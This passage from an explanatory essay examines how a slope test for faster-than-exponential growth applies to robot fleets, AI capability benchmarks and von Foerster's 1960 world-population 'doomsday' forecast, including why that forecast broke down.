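Small differences in slope are hard to measure. Suppose a company with 1,000 robots is adding 500 a year. When it has 10,000, it will add 5,000 a year if m is 1 and about 5,600 if m is 1.05. One new production line or one bad quarter could produce a difference of that size.

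*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the number of observations the test needs. That number rises with the scatter in growth and falls with the square of m − 1 and with the range of sizes observed. Suppose quarterly growth scatters by 20% around the trend, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting m = 1.05 at the usual 5% significance level. Over a tenfold increase in fleet size, it would need about 220 independent observations. At 50% growth, a tenfold increase takes under five years and yields only 18 quarterly observations, enough to detect an m of about 1.18 or more. To detect 1.05, the company would need roughly ten and a half years of data, during which the fleet would grow about 200-fold.

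Errors in the recorded size usually flatten the slope, because they spread the points sideways without any matching change in growth. If fleet sizes span a tenfold range, random errors of about 26% in those sizes would turn a true slope of 1.1 into an estimate of about 0.95. A company knows how many robots it has, but outside estimates of the number of humanoids in the world could easily be that far off. Jafari and colleagues suggest correcting for this with statistical smoothing or a second measurement whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

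### Whether the slope test can certify safety

Jafari and colleagues want to apply the slope test to AI capability by estimating the slope over a moving window of benchmark results and testing whether it is above 1. They write that the result "certifies nonsingularity", meaning there will be no blowup, if the test repeatedly fails to show a slope above 1 and capability growth also stays under a ceiling that satisfies Osgood's condition. They hope operators and regulators will use such results to decide when to slow or stop a system.

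The test can't support that conclusion. It may fail to find acceleration because there is none or because the data are too poor, and poorer data make it easier to pass. The company with 18 quarters of data would usually pass even if m were 1.05 and its equation led to a blowup. Li and colleagues prove a related result for their own test, which is that no test with a fixed number of observations can rule out acceleration of every strength, because sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth. Elsewhere, Jafari and colleagues require a cautious upper estimate of the slope to be at most 1. This stricter rule is better, but it still covers only the sizes already observed, and the returns can change at larger sizes.

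The ceiling doesn't solve this problem, because Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate how it varies with capability from the observed data, which don't show how it behaves at higher levels. If physics or engineering guaranteed a ceiling of the right form at every level of capability, that would rule out a blowup without any slope test.

Their slope also depends on where the capability scale has its zero, just as adding 1,000 to every Elo score changed the exponent for phone packaging. They set capability to zero at a chosen reference date and say that this choice doesn't affect the slope. Suppose capability starts at 1 and follows the growth equation with m = 1.2. If an analyst subtracts 1 so that the scale starts at zero, the measured slope also starts at zero and passes 1 only after the original quantity reaches 6, so a process on its way to a blowup would look safe until then. The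 number of robots has a natural zero, so the slope test suits fleets better than benchmark scores.

A slope well above 1 over a wide range of sizes is still evidence that growth was faster than exponential, and a slope well below 1 is evidence that it wasn't. But a company can't determine from the slope why its fleet grew.

### Growth paid for by outside investors

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and builds 100 a year. Investors pay for production to grow at a continuous 50% a year for reasons unrelated to the robots' data, skill or earnings, so there is no feedback loop. After five years the company has about 3,240 robots and builds about 1,220 a year. Production has grown 12-fold while the fleet has grown just over threefold, so the slope is about 2.1. With the fleet's current growth rate of 38%, the date formula predicts a blowup in less than two and a half years.

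The fleet's growth rate will level off at 50% a year. The slope is high because the fleet began with many old robots, and production grew faster than the fleet. Investment is a confounder, since it drives both production and, with a delay, the size of the fleet.

Adding investment to the regression helps only partly. Investors may be paying because the fleet has grown and the robots have improved. Their money would then be part of the loop, and holding it constant would hide some of the feedback. A change in funding unrelated to robots, such as a drop caused by higher interest rates, would provide better evidence. If production fell in line with the funding, the loop was contributing little to growth. Jafari and colleagues leave methods for estimating cause and effect to future work.

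In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) model two kinds of growth separately. In one equation, people pay for and organise the production of humanoid robots. In the other, robots help to produce more robots. They fit only the first equation, using about 10,000 humanoids in 2025, a forecast of a billion in 2050, and a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States for the timing in between. They leave the second unfitted because there are no production data yet for estimating how much each robot's contribution to building others depends on the size of the fleet.

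In their fitted scenario, a billion humanoids exist by 2050 without robots building robots. Yearly additions rise for most of the period, but the implied growth rate falls from an average of 83% a year before 2030 to about 50% in 2036–38 and 10% in 2048–50. The slope test would give an m below 1 over the whole period.

Zaccone and colleagues then ask what would happen if robots did build robots, assuming that each robot's output rises exponentially with the size of the fleet. With any positive feedback of this form, the equation blows up once the robots more than replace themselves. With an early start, there can be as many humanoids as people by 2050 in the model. They call that run a deliberately extreme stress test. The form of the feedback is assumed, so the run isn't evidence that a real fleet would behave this way.

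### The population forecast for 2026

The longest test of a blowup date so far is the forecast for world population by von Foerster and his co-authors. The formula they fitted in 1960 was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exact day they named, 13 November 2026, was a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

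Von Foerster and his co-authors were impressed by how stable the date seemed. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the population figures of his time to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the relative error shrank only modestly over a thousand years.

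Even that may be too generous. Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko finds that one curve fits population until about 1700 and a much steeper one fits it from then until 2000. The steeper curve reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960, but the earlier curve doesn't until 3130. A forecaster in the late 1500s who fitted the earlier curve would therefore have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the steeper curve gives. By 1700 the exponent was much the same on both curves, but the constant k roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

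The date and the exponent are also hard to estimate separately. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the blowup date for data up to 2000. According to Yakovenko, their fits correspond to m values of about 2.14, 1.99 and 1.88, differences too small to matter given the scatter in the data. If m is 2, a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the blowup, so there is no need to guess the date first.

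### Kremer's loop of people and technology

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a mechanism for this pattern of population growth, which a good fit alone doesn't explain. The mechanism is much like the robot loop. A larger population has more inventors, who improve technology, and better technology lets the land feed even more people.

In the simplest version, every person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. Whenever technology raises income per person above a certain level, the population grows until income per person falls back to that level. The growth rate of population is then proportional to the growth rate of technology, and therefore to the population itself, which gives m = 2.

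The model still blows up if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population then rises only as about the two-thirds power of population, so m is about 1.67, which is above 1.

In Kremer's population table, population rose about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and the 1960s, and its yearly growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2.0%. Those two points give a rough estimate for m of about 1.92. Kremer also finds that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve is, because a worldwide trend can't explain differences between separate societies.

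### When and why the fit broke

The next table compares population with the 1960 formula. The growth rates are Kremer's averages for the decade that begins in each year. The last column applies the date formula with m = 2, so the time to blowup is 1/g.

| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade | Blowup date implied by that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
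| 1940 | 2.21 | 2.17 | 1.28% | 2023 |
| 1950 | 2.52 | 2.45 | 1.82% | 2010 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 2.02% | 2015 |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.31 | 1.86% | 2029 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 4.01 | 1.81% | 2040 |

Sources disagree about when population growth broke from the predicted curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the break only a few years after the 1960 paper, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that it became evident in the late 1970s. But Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the curve in 1994. Yakovenko dates the break to after 2000.

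These accounts are mostly compatible, because some describe the growth rate and others the total. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). Population was by then well above the formula's prediction, and the prediction caught up only after about three decades of slower growth. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well until the 1990s, but the problem was visible much earlier in the growth rates. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the growth rates imply an m of about 0.7, and the predicted date moved 25 years later. By 2020 growth was below 1%, which puts the date after 2120.

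Once population fell behind the curve, the gap widened quickly. For mid-2023, the formula gives about 54 billion people, but the actual figure was 8.06 billion. The blowup date is also a poor guide to later population. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion around 2030, but world population has already roughly reached that level and is still growing. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 10.6 billion in 2092.

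Kremer's fuller model explains the break. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so as technology improved faster, births could no longer keep pace and income per person rose. People who become richer have more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at high incomes, so rising income eventually slowed population growth. In terms of the robot loop, the response of production to capability weakened and then changed sign. Technology kept improving after 1963, but it no longer led to proportionally more people. A curve fitted to the earlier centuries, when it did, could not have predicted this change.
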